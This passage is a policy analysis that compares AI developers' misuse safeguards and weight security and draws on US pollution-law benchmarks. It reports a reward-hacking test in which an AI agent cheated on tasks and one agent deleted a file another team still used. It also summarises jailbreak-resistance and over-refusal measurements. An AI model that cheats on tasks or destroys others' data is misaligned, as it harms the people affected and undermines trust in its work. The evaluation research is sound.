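The tracker also shows how much models from one developer can differ, most clearly in its test of "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. This test measures a model's own conduct more than misuse by its users. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models cheated in 0.8% and 1.1%. A score for "Google" would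 therefore mean little unless it named the model, and a regulator that tested only flagships could miss the weakest model on sale.

Open-weight models did worst in the tracker, according to Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), also from December, combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' APIs and runs open-weight models locally without added classifiers, since that is how a motivated attacker would use them.

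Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model itself from refusals by the API around it. The distinction matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the API's filter. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. The biosecurity nonprofit received several versions of the model before its release, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. An early copy of that version rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the problem.

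Not every ranking has Anthropic and OpenAI on top. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5, ranks Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models but ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. F5 tested a newer Grok than FAR.AI did and used a different test, so the two results don't contradict each other. But F5's ranking is a good reason not to treat xAI's position in July as permanent.

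### Errors to expect in the measurements

A model can score well on safety by refusing too much. *RefusalBench* gave 18 frontier models identical prompts about biological research, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Youden's *J* is a better measure. Here, it is roughly the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better than they were at spotting requests with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

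The two tests measure different abilities, so this result doesn't contradict FAR.AI's ranking, even though it looks like the reverse. One ability is telling dangerous requests from harmless ones when nobody is disguising them, and the other is resisting attacks. A benchmark needs to cover both, because otherwise developers could meet it by making their models useless to biologists.

How far apart developers appear also depends on how hard the test is. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which are old now but include Meta. On the easiest of its misuse tests, every developer scored between 0.92 and 1.00. On the harder HarmBench, the scores were 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.66 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 0.40 for Grok 4. The averages across all five tests ranged only from 0.84 to 0.98, which made the industry look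 fairly uniform.

The measured gap between developers' safeguards can depend on conversation length and model settings. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over several messages. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. Over several messages, the rates rose to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.7% for GPT-5.4. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-message attacks by 45 percentage points. Customers may not know which mode a product uses, so a benchmark should apply to the settings the public gets.

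Testers also get unequal access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared how long outside evaluators had with each company's model and how deeply they could examine it. A developer that allows closer inspection will probably have more faults on record, which could make it look worse in a careless comparison. FAR.AI avoids this problem by using only public APIs, but it can't see which layer stopped an attack. It seems sensible to rank developers on tests that use public access, and to use deeper access to find out why one of them fails.

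Developers also change safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeated 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most scores were flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. FAR.AI gave developers its unredacted findings before publication to let them make repairs, and some of the weaknesses may already be gone. A regulator relying on the July scores in December could be judging safeguards that no longer exist. Repeating the test would not be expensive, since the whole random search against Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700.

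## How far apart developers' weight security is

Nobody outside the companies knows how far apart developers are on weight security. Anthropic has published fairly detailed claims about its own protections, and Google DeepMind has named target levels. OpenAI, Meta and xAI have promised little that an outsider could check. FAR.AI could easily measure the gap in misuse safeguards because any customer can send a model a dangerous request, but there is no equivalent test for weight security.

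The gap matters because theft defeats most other safeguards. A thief escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals, as Sella Nevo, a security researcher, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, but less than half a cent to generate 1,000 tokens (word fragments) with a stolen model. If Developer B copied A's misuse classifier but left its weights poorly protected, it would still be exposed to this. (Theft is beside the point for open-weight models.)

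### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker that a system at that level would probably stop, and suggested minimum measures for each. The budgets and team sizes below come from AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which summarises RAND's attacker categories.

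- **SL1** should stop amateurs. The developer uses multifactor authentication, restricts access to sensitive files and updates its software fairly often. Modern cloud services provide much of this protection.
- **SL2** should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort, with up to $10,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer keeps weights on servers and off staff laptops, logs sensitive access and brings in outside reviewers. This level does not cover insiders.
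- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The outside attackers might be ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million and several months. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team tries to break in. The developer needs two independent layers of security.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which might involve 100 people, a year of work and up to $10 million. The developer isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and has four independent layers.
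- **SL5** should stop most of the operations that the world's most capable states treat as top priorities. The developer stores weights on a completely isolated network, supervises everyone who enters, and has eight independent layers.

SL3 is meant to stop almost the same attacker as the EU Code of Practice, so the Code's signatories have in effect committed to security close to SL3.

The threat from insiders accounts for much of the jump from SL2 to SL3. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who is 98% sure that any one of the 50 employees with full access to the weights won't leak them. If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With ten employees, it rises to about 82%. But RAND's experts disagreed over how far to cut access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access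 fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

The higher levels are much harder to reach, and experts agree less about what they require. RAND found broad agreement on SL1 and SL2, and some disagreement about the details of SL3. For the highest levels, opinions ranged from the view that SL3's measures would stop every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

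Lead times are also uncertain. A competent company can probably put most SL1 and SL2 measures in place quickly, since they are largely commercial products and good habits. SL3 takes more reorganisation, because researchers have to change how they work with the weights. SL4 may require changes to the data centre. RAND advises developers who need a high level within a few years to start the slowest measures early.

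In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Nevo later called it years away in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and estimated that full-scale government facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force, which is developing the necessary standards and technology, thinks work on buildings and hardware must start now for SL5 to be an option by 2028 or 2029.

The most recent report, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), is a little more hopeful. It finds that developers could already use proven technology to build very secure data centres for running models. These centres would have limited connections, fixed software and tight physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. A company serving millions of customers could hardly move its whole business into one.

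### What developers promise and claim

A developer's statement about security may be a commitment to do something, a claim to have done it, or a report of an outside check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on weight security in 11 of 12 published safety frameworks, all but the one from the Korean company Naver. None of the statements in this table reports an outside check.

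| Developer | Public position | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Applied its ASL-3 security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | Claim of implementation |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels based on RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 | Commitment |
| OpenAI | "Appropriate security controls" for models with high-risk capabilities | Commitment without a RAND level |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Enhanced security for new models in 2025 | Claim of implementation |
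| Meta and xAI | Frameworks that cover weight security | Commitment |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No published safety framework as of June 2026 | None |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Despite the similar name, it differs from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. SL3 does not exclude them, so a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

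Later that month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described how the company had put the standard into practice. One measure limits how fast data can leave its systems. For illustration, slowing the transfer of a one-terabyte model from one gigabit per second to ten megabits per second would lengthen it from about two hours to more than nine days, giving security staff far longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about how well such limits work. Anthropic said it was still improving these limits and its protection against more sophisticated insiders. Admitting this makes its account more believable, but the account is still self-reported.

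Anthropic has since loosened some of its commitments. Its old policy promised to pause development if it could not implement the required protections before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which opens with recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. The affected mitigations included a RAND security level. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing.

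Google DeepMind's framework is easier to compare with RAND's scale, but not all of its targets are high. Nevo criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, since SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. By signing the EU Code, Google seems to have accepted a stricter duty than its own framework set for this threshold. According to a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the framework does not list the measures for each level, because the company expects them to change substantially.

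OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives only examples of security controls. Nevo objected that it doesn't commit the company to any concrete measure or benchmark, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The precautions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in 2025 included "enhanced" security, according to Bengio and colleagues, but that term doesn't specify which attackers the measures would stop.

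The Future of Life Institute's comparison gives no RAND level for Meta or xAI. xAI has, however, signed the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, a fairly demanding commitment that Meta has not made. The three Chinese companies have published no safety frameworks from which to place them on the scale, but that does not show that their security is poor.

### Why competitors' practice is hard to measure

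Developers have good reason to keep the details secret, because a full description of A's defences would help a thief plan an attack, and even a public ranking could show thieves which company to try first. A 2025 talk hosted by FAR.AI, *Security*, noted that developers' actual levels were not public and that some still had weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Storing weights on a laptop would fail even SL2.

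Records of known thefts do not help much either, because an absence of known thefts could mean strong security, weak interest from thieves or an undetected theft. Nevo gave the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers got into more than 200 organisations through a software update and went undetected for about 14 months. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

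Comparing claims is difficult even when every developer is honest. Two companies could both describe their controls as "aligned with SL3" although one lets 20 people reach the weights and the other 500. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a developer encrypts its main copy perfectly but leaves a second copy on a poorly protected server, a thief can steal the second copy. An average score across controls would hide this weakness. Averaging levels across companies is also misleading, because the levels rank security without measuring the gaps between them, so a company at SL2 and another at SL4 do not together provide SL3 protection.

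### Checking security without publishing the details

A confidential audit is probably the most practical check for now. The auditor inspects the systems, tries to break in and publishes a conclusion without the details. The audit can show that controls existed and withstood the auditor's attacks on the test dates, but not that they would stop a foreign intelligence service, because commercial testers lack its tools. The result also depends on who picks the auditor and how much the auditor may see.

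Anthropic's 2026 policy includes external review of its risk reports. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, has had the power to approve the reviewers. That review could become a useful outside check if it covers weight security in enough depth. State audit requirements could help in the same way.

Companies are easier to compare if each developer, or preferably an auditor, attests that every control on a published list is in place. This is already possible for some controls, because RAND's SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard, and SL4 requires compliance with FedRAMP High, a standard for cloud services. But an attestation might show only that a control exists, and a company may concentrate on passing the checklist. RAND warned that its levels were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance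 regime".

A security standard suited to AI data centres is still in development. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that none existed specifically for them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from February 2026, argues that ordinary standards fit badly because normal monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data, and because shutting down a system to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time. It recommends adapting an established standard until a dedicated one is ready.

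In July, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop with sessions on a RAND standard for SL3, an SL5 standard and a government framework (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from the same month, examines where existing protections fall short. An agreed SL3 standard would help a regulator most, since SL3 is close to what the EU Code already requires.

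Government testing could provide the strongest evidence of weight security. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and attempts to deceive staff. Withstanding these attacks would support a developer's claim of SL4 or SL5 much better than any certificate could. But governments have few such teams and would probably keep the results secret, and a developer might not want a foreign government to learn its weaknesses.

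These checks are useful only if someone acts on a bad result. In a study of nuclear, chemical and healthcare security, RAND identified four things a compliance system needs: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Voluntary audits of AI developers provide at most some of these.

### Is a level available once one firm has reached it?

If an auditor confirms that A has reached SL3 while every other developer is at SL2, SL3 looks available to B in the ordinary sense. The measures are public, security firms know how to carry out most of them, and A has shown that a frontier developer can use them and still sell its products. To reach SL3, B needs money, staff and time more than it needs A's secrets. A regulator could reasonably give B a deadline, much as the court in *Baker* gave the better-informed employers two years to act.

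SL4 is a harder case because A might have reached it with custom hardware or a purpose-built data centre, while B rents computing power from a cloud company that offers neither. A's success would prove that SL4 is possible, but B could not be expected to match it until suppliers sold the equipment or B had time to build its own. At SL5, B might also need help from its government, which spending more would not guarantee.

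If A merely announces that it has reached SL4, the claim should carry little weight. A could exaggerate to impose costs on its competitors, or stay quiet to avoid setting a standard that regulators would enforce against everyone, including A. A rule based on the leader's claims would reward both exaggeration and silence.

Nevo argues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security when its competitors do not, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for revising its policy. If they are right, every developer could afford a higher level of security provided that all had to reach it together, but none will go first, so the leader and the median would both be too low. A requirement that specifies the attacker developers must defend against, as the EU Code does, avoids this problem because it does not depend on any company having moved first.

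## How US pollution law chose between the best plant and the average of the best

US pollution law uses both the best plant and the average of the best plants as benchmarks. Under the Clean Water Act, existing plants first had to match the average of the best performers in their industry, and later, for toxic pollutants, the best plant. Under the Clean Air Act, new plants must control toxic emissions as well as the best plant does, while existing plants must match the average of a top group. Neither law uses the industry median. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has applied these rules for decades, and courts have repeatedly had to decide which plants count as the best.

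### The Clean Water Act's two steps

In 1972 Congress set a goal of ending all discharges of pollutants into the nation's waters by 1985, and gave industry two earlier deadlines. By July 1977, existing plants had to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available". By 1983 they had to meet tighter limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable", though Congress later postponed this to 1989.

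Despite these names, plants do not have to install any particular technology. EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* explains that the agency bases a numerical limit on what a model technology can achieve, and plants can meet that limit however they like. The limits don't depend on the condition of the river that receives the waste, although other rules can require stricter limits where the water is still too dirty.

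For the "best practicable" standard, EPA traditionally averages the best performances by plants of various ages, sizes and processes. If the whole industry performs badly, EPA can require more than any plant currently achieves, provided the technology is practical. This partly answers the worry that a benchmark based on competitors fails when none of them performs well. The "best available" standard is stricter. In *Southwestern Electric Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated its earlier holding that limits under this standard must reflect "the single best-performing plant in an industrial field".

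The two standards also treat cost differently. For "best practicable", EPA compares the total cost with the pollution removed. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's main Senate sponsor, said this comparison should exclude a technology only where the extra reduction was "wholly out of proportion" to its cost, which is close to the British test of gross disproportion. For "best available", EPA considers whether the industry as a whole can afford the technology, but does not weigh the cost against the benefits.

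An "average of the best" can be fairly generous, as the Fifth Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1989) shows. EPA was setting "best practicable" limits for 304 plants that made organic chemicals, plastics and synthetic fibres. It selected the 99 plants that used a particular kind of biological treatment, then kept the 71 that met a performance threshold. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that 71 out of 99 could hardly be the "best". The court instead compared the 71 with all 304 plants, about 23% of the industry, and upheld the limits. That comparison seems a little lenient towards EPA, since the agency's first cut sorted plants by technology, not by how much they polluted.

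The industry also argued that the same limits were too expensive. EPA expected them to remove 108 million pounds of pollution a year for $76.6 million, or 71 cents a pound. Plants were already paying 38 cents a pound for the pollution they removed. The industry wanted EPA to stop at the point where the cost per pound starts to climb steeply. The court replied that the Act contains no such test, and that 71 cents was not high enough to make EPA's decision unreasonable.

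### The Clean Air Act floor

Before 1990, EPA had to regulate toxic air pollutants based on their health risk, with an "ample margin of safety". In 18 years it listed only eight pollutants and issued standards for seven, according to a later appeals court ruling, *White Stallion Energy Center, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*. (The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2015 on a separate question about cost.) In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to start from what the best plants were already achieving.

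This history is probably the best argument for using competitors as a benchmark. Pollution regulators who first had to establish a safe level of risk regulated very little. Estimates of how much risk a misuse classifier removes are at least as rough as the estimates those regulators had, so a regulator that waited for good ones might wait just as long.

The U.S. Code sets a minimum level of strictness, which EPA calls the "floor". A new plant must do at least as well as the "best controlled similar source". Existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best 12% in their category, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), a decision by the D.C. Circuit appeals court, describes two steps. EPA first sets the floor without considering cost, then considers cost when deciding whether a stricter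 "beyond-the-floor" limit is achievable.

Suppose 50 plants make the same product, and the best six (12%) emit 2, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 grams of a pollutant per tonne. The floor is 2 grams for new plants, the best plant's rate, and 5 grams for existing ones, the average of the six. The floor stays at 5 even if the median plant emits 20 grams and its owner proves that reaching 5 would be ruinous. EPA considers cost only when deciding whether to set a limit stricter than the floor, say 3 grams for existing plants. If the category had the same leaders but only 20 plants, EPA would average the best five and get 4.6 grams.

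EPA makes this calculation separately for each pollutant, an approach the D.C. Circuit accepted in *U.S. Sugar* (2016). In categories with 30 or more plants, the Act excludes from the average any plant that first reached the Act's lowest achievable emission rate too recently, generally within the 18 months before EPA proposed the standard. An AI regulator could similarly allow time to see whether a new safeguard works before using it to raise the requirement for all developers.

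| Standard | Benchmark | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Water, "best practicable" | Average of the best existing plants | EPA compares it with the benefits |
| Water, "best available" | Best existing plant | The industry must be able to afford it |
| Water, new plants | Best demonstrated technology | EPA considers it |
| Air toxics floor, existing plants | Average of the best 12%, or of the best five in small categories | None |
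| Air toxics floor, new plants | Best similar plant | None |
| Air toxics, beyond the floor | Greatest reduction that is achievable | EPA considers it |

### EPA's attempts to soften the floor

EPA at first applied the floor less strictly than the statute's text suggests. The D.C. Circuit's *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001) concerned EPA's standards for incinerators and kilns that burn hazardous waste. For existing plants, EPA had found the best 12% and identified the main control technology that the better half of them used. It then set the floor at the highest emissions from any plant that used this technology properly, even if that plant was outside the best 12%. If the top plants in the example above all used fabric filters, and the worst plant with a well-run fabric filter emitted 18 grams, the floor would be 18 grams instead of 5.

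According to *The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor* (Friedland, 2002), EPA took the worst result as the level that every user of the technology could consistently achieve, because any equipment performs unevenly. It seems harsh to punish a plant that has bought the right equipment and runs it well.

The court rejected this approach because Congress had told EPA to use what the best plants achieved, not what every plant with the same equipment could achieve. The equipment explained only part of the difference between plants. Some had better versions of it, used it with other controls, or burned cleaner waste. In EPA's data, dioxin levels in the larger group ranged from 0.005 to 38.5 nanograms per cubic metre, a 7,700-fold difference. EPA had also considered averaging the top 12% and adding an allowance for normal variation, but dropped the idea because it could not show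 that all plants with the equipment would meet the resulting limit. The court took this as a sign that the worst plants' performance was a poor indicator of what the best plants achieved.

This part of the ruling applies well to AI. A regulator that checked only whether a developer has a misuse classifier would repeat EPA's mistake.

EPA tried a variation on its method for brick and ceramics kilns and lost again in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). It first proposed basing the floor for existing large brick kilns on the cleanest technologies in use. Brickmakers objected that some kilns had no sewer access for the wastewater from one of these devices, and that other devices would disrupt production. EPA then left those technologies out of its ranking and based the floor on the next best. The court held that EPA could not redefine "best performing"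 to mean a level that every kiln could reach. EPA had also set no limit for some other kinds of kiln because even the top ones had no pollution controls, and the court rejected that too.

The most awkward part of the decision concerns kilns that pollute less because they happen to be near cleaner clay, which is too heavy to move far. EPA wanted to count only deliberate efforts to reduce pollution, but the court held that the reason for a plant's low emissions does not matter. Applied to AI, this rule could let a developer that sells only to a few vetted laboratories set the benchmark for one that serves the public. An AI regulator would do better to compare developers that have similar users.

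### Exceptions and adjustments

Judge Williams, who agreed with the brick decision, pointed out that a floor could be more expensive than anything EPA would call "achievable" once it considered cost. He suggested dividing plants into reasonable subcategories by class, type or size, each with its own best performers. Subcategories are also common in water rules. EPA split the inorganic chemicals industry into 22, for example. But in the 1989 chemicals case, the Fifth Circuit held that EPA did not have to create one for plants that had installed less effective treatment ponds. A plant's circumstances can justify a separate subcategory, but choosing weaker equipment does not. By the same reasoning, B could not ask for a subcategory of developers that rely on refusal training.

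A plant has to meet its limit all the time, so EPA may set the limit by estimating how the best plants would perform in the worst conditions they can reasonably expect. Under *Cement Kiln*, EPA needs evidence that the estimate describes the best plants and not weaker ones.

Small sources of toxic air pollution can get an easier standard, based on "generally available" technology or management practices. To count as small, a site must emit less than 10 tons a year of any one listed pollutant and less than 25 tons of all of them together, so a small company with a very dirty plant doesn't qualify. If AI law copied this test, a developer's eligibility for an easier standard would depend first on how dangerous its models are and then on its revenue. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA declined to exempt small chemical plants that discharge into public sewers, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision.

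An unusual plant may be able to get a variance, which is a limit of its own. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Train* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed EPA to set industry-wide water limits as long as it made some allowance for differences between existing plants. The Court allowed no variances for new plants. EPA's *Steam Electric Final Rule* (1980) explains that variances exist because EPA does not study every plant before it sets a national limit. To get one, a plant has to show that it is fundamentally different from the plants EPA did study.

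The U.S. Supreme Court's *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980) held that an owner's inability to pay did not excuse a plant from the "best practicable" standard, which was based on the average of the best plants. Congress had expected many of the worst performers either to comply or to "cease production". The stricter "best available" standard, based on the single best plant, made an exception for owners who did as much as they could afford and still made reasonable progress.

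This combination seems a sensible model for AI safeguards. Every developer would have to meet a firm minimum, and poorer developers could get more time or a partial exemption only for requirements above that minimum. The exemptions would have to be narrow. The Environmental Law Reporter (1982) warned that variances can "deflate the entire program" if companies use them to reopen cost questions the regulator has already settled.

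Existing plants generally get up to three years to meet a new standard, but the Clean Air Act offered six more to plants that cut their toxic emissions by 90% before EPA proposed the standard. AI developers may need a similar incentive, because a leader that expects its best safeguards to become mandatory has a reason to hold back.

The limits are supposed to tighten as technology improves. EPA must review its water guidelines every year, and the U.S. Code's *Effluent limitations* requires a review of "best available" limits at least every five years. EPA must review its standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years. With some exceptions, the Clean Water Act also forbids a renewed permit from having weaker limits than the one it replaces. California's SB 53 has no such bar on weakening a safety framework.

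### Costs, closures and delay

According to the Fifth Circuit, Congress expected that the "best practicable" standard might close many plants and eliminate 50,000 to 125,000 jobs. Forecasts for the stricter second standard were milder. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Clean Water Act of 1977* (1977) drew on a study by a national commission, which predicted that this standard would raise prices by an average of only 1.1% by 1985. The commission expected few closures, many of them among old, small, single-plant firms that would probably have failed anyway.

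The commission made its forecasts years before the deadline, and EPA's figures for the chemicals industry were also advance estimates, so the actual effects may have been quite different. These estimates show that lawmakers and regulators thought firms could bear the costs, which is much weaker evidence than data on what firms paid or how many closed.

The evidence of delay is stronger. Chemical plants were supposed to meet "best practicable" limits by 1977, but the industry was still fighting EPA's limits in court in 1989, in a case with a 600,000-page administrative record. Congress asked for air toxics standards in 1990. EPA issued its standards for brick kilns in 2003, and the D.C. Circuit struck them down in 2007.

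Power plants are the worst example. EPA did not update their water limits between 1982 and 2015, although the plants produced about 30% of the toxic pollutants that regulated industries discharged into surface waters. Many plants still relied on settling ponds, which EPA called "largely ineffective" against toxic pollutants, even though better methods had become affordable and widely available. The 2015 rule kept the ponds as the "best available" technology for two kinds of wastewater, and the Fifth Circuit struck down those parts of the rule in 2019.

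The same history makes it hard to credit the laws with much innovation, at least in that industry. Courts describe the Clean Water Act as "technology-forcing" because its limits are supposed to tighten as methods improve, which pushes firms to develop better ones. A limit that stays the same for 33 years doesn't create that pressure. A benchmark based on the best performer can even discourage improvement, since a company with several plants may not want one of them to set an expensive standard for the others.

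Delay would be much more damaging in AI. Developers replaced all four models in FAR.AI's July 2026 test within months, so even a five-year review would come many model generations too late. An AI regulator would need a benchmark that updates without a new rule each time, perhaps through a standard test repeated every few months.

### How far the analogy goes

EPA can measure a chimney's emissions, and a well-maintained filter that works this year will probably work about as well next year. People who attack AI models learn from their failures and share what works, so a developer that matches another's earlier score against the same old attacks may still be poorly protected. The comparison is fair only if a tester runs the same current attacks on both developers' models at about the same time.

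The best results are also hard to express as a number. A regulator can average actual values, such as 2 and 4 grams. But FAR.AI could give only lower bounds on the cost of attacking Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and averaging those wouldn't show what the leaders achieved. The regulator could require B to withstand the same test, but that still wouldn't show how much better A is.

Nobody has a comparable public test for weight security. The Clean Air Act has a fallback for cases where measuring emissions is impracticable. EPA can require certain equipment or work practices, but must accept an alternative that reduces emissions at least as much. An AI regulator could similarly require the controls on a published list. In the brick case, the court held that a lack of data alone did not justify EPA's use of this fallback. By that standard, a regulator could prescribe practices for weight security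 but would have to set a measurable target for misuse safeguards, which outsiders can test.

Pollution from one plant adds to pollution from the others, so cleaning up any plant helps, and a weaker limit for one small plant does limited damage. But attackers can switch to an AI model with weaker safeguards, so exempting one capable model could undo much of the protection the rest of the industry has paid for. Exemptions should therefore be rarer in AI than in pollution law.

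Pollution law holds new plants to stricter standards than existing ones because designers can build the best controls into a new plant from the start. Frontier developers release new models so often that most of their important products would count as new, which favours the leading-developer benchmark. The comparison is weaker for weight security, since a new model may run in an old data centre with the same staff and access rules.

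The biggest problem is the small number of developers. EPA had over 500 brick kilns to compare, so the best 12% included at least 60, and no single kiln could move the average much. In the hypothetical industry of seven developers described earlier, 12% is less than one developer. The rule for small categories would instead average the best five, whose safeguards blocked 98%, 96%, 91%, 70% and 55% of attacks. The benchmark would be 82%, well below the leader's 98%, and one of the five developers used to set it would have let through 45% of attacks.

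## Choosing between the leader, a top group and the median

The best default is probably to require what at least two or three comparable developers already do. This rule is often nearly as strict as the leading-developer benchmark, but it doesn't depend on one firm's choices. The median is a poor alternative because, in such a small industry, it depends mostly on which developers the regulator counts, as scores for nine companies show.

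### Nine companies, four medians

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of its index, using 37 indicators in six areas that range from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts did the grading. Scores follow the American school scale, where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33.

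The table applies each benchmark to these scores for four possible peer sets.

| Peer set | Leader | Average of best three | Average of best five | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine companies | 2.66 | 2.32 | 1.83 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| Eight, without Mistral | 2.66 | 2.32 | 1.83 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Six, without the three that failed | 2.66 | 2.32 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Five with a published safety framework | 2.66 | 2.32 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 2.01 |

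The median more than doubles from the first row to the last, although no company's safeguards have changed. Meta, at 1.32, is above the median in the first two rows and below it in the other two. The leader's score and the average of the best three stay the same in all four rows.

A case can be made for each of these peer sets. The institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models and their investment in new ones, but it also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European company. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten when the selection was made. These choices are sensible for an index that aims to inform the public, but a regulator that used the index's median would also be adopting them. Leaving out Mistral raises the median from 0.88 to 1.10, and leaving out DeepSeek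 as well raises it to 1.32.

If all nine companies are counted, the median developer is Z.ai, which has no published safety framework and got an F for risk assessment. Developer B could therefore meet a median benchmark while doing very little.

The average of the best five, the Clean Air Act's rule for small categories, also works badly here. Five is more than half of the nine companies, so the top group includes one with a D-. In the last row, the best five are the whole peer set, and their average is lower than the median. A top group of three makes more sense for an industry of this size.

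A regulator that still wants to use a median should publish its rule for choosing peers before it sees any scores. Otherwise every developer near the middle will argue about which developers to include.

### Limits of the index

These scores are useful for comparing benchmarks, but a regulator should not use them as the requirement. The overall score averages six areas, several of which have little to do with stopping misuse or theft. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

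The grades are expert judgements. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every area, so a gap of 0.01, like the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, is too small to matter. The larger gaps may partly reflect openness, since the five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so a careful but secretive developer would probably score badly.

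The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, criticised a change to OpenAI's safety policy that Fortune (2025) covered. In November, the institute also condemned Anthropic, the company it ranks first, for racing towards AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That makes favouritism towards Anthropic unlikely, though the institute's views could still influence which indicators it chooses.

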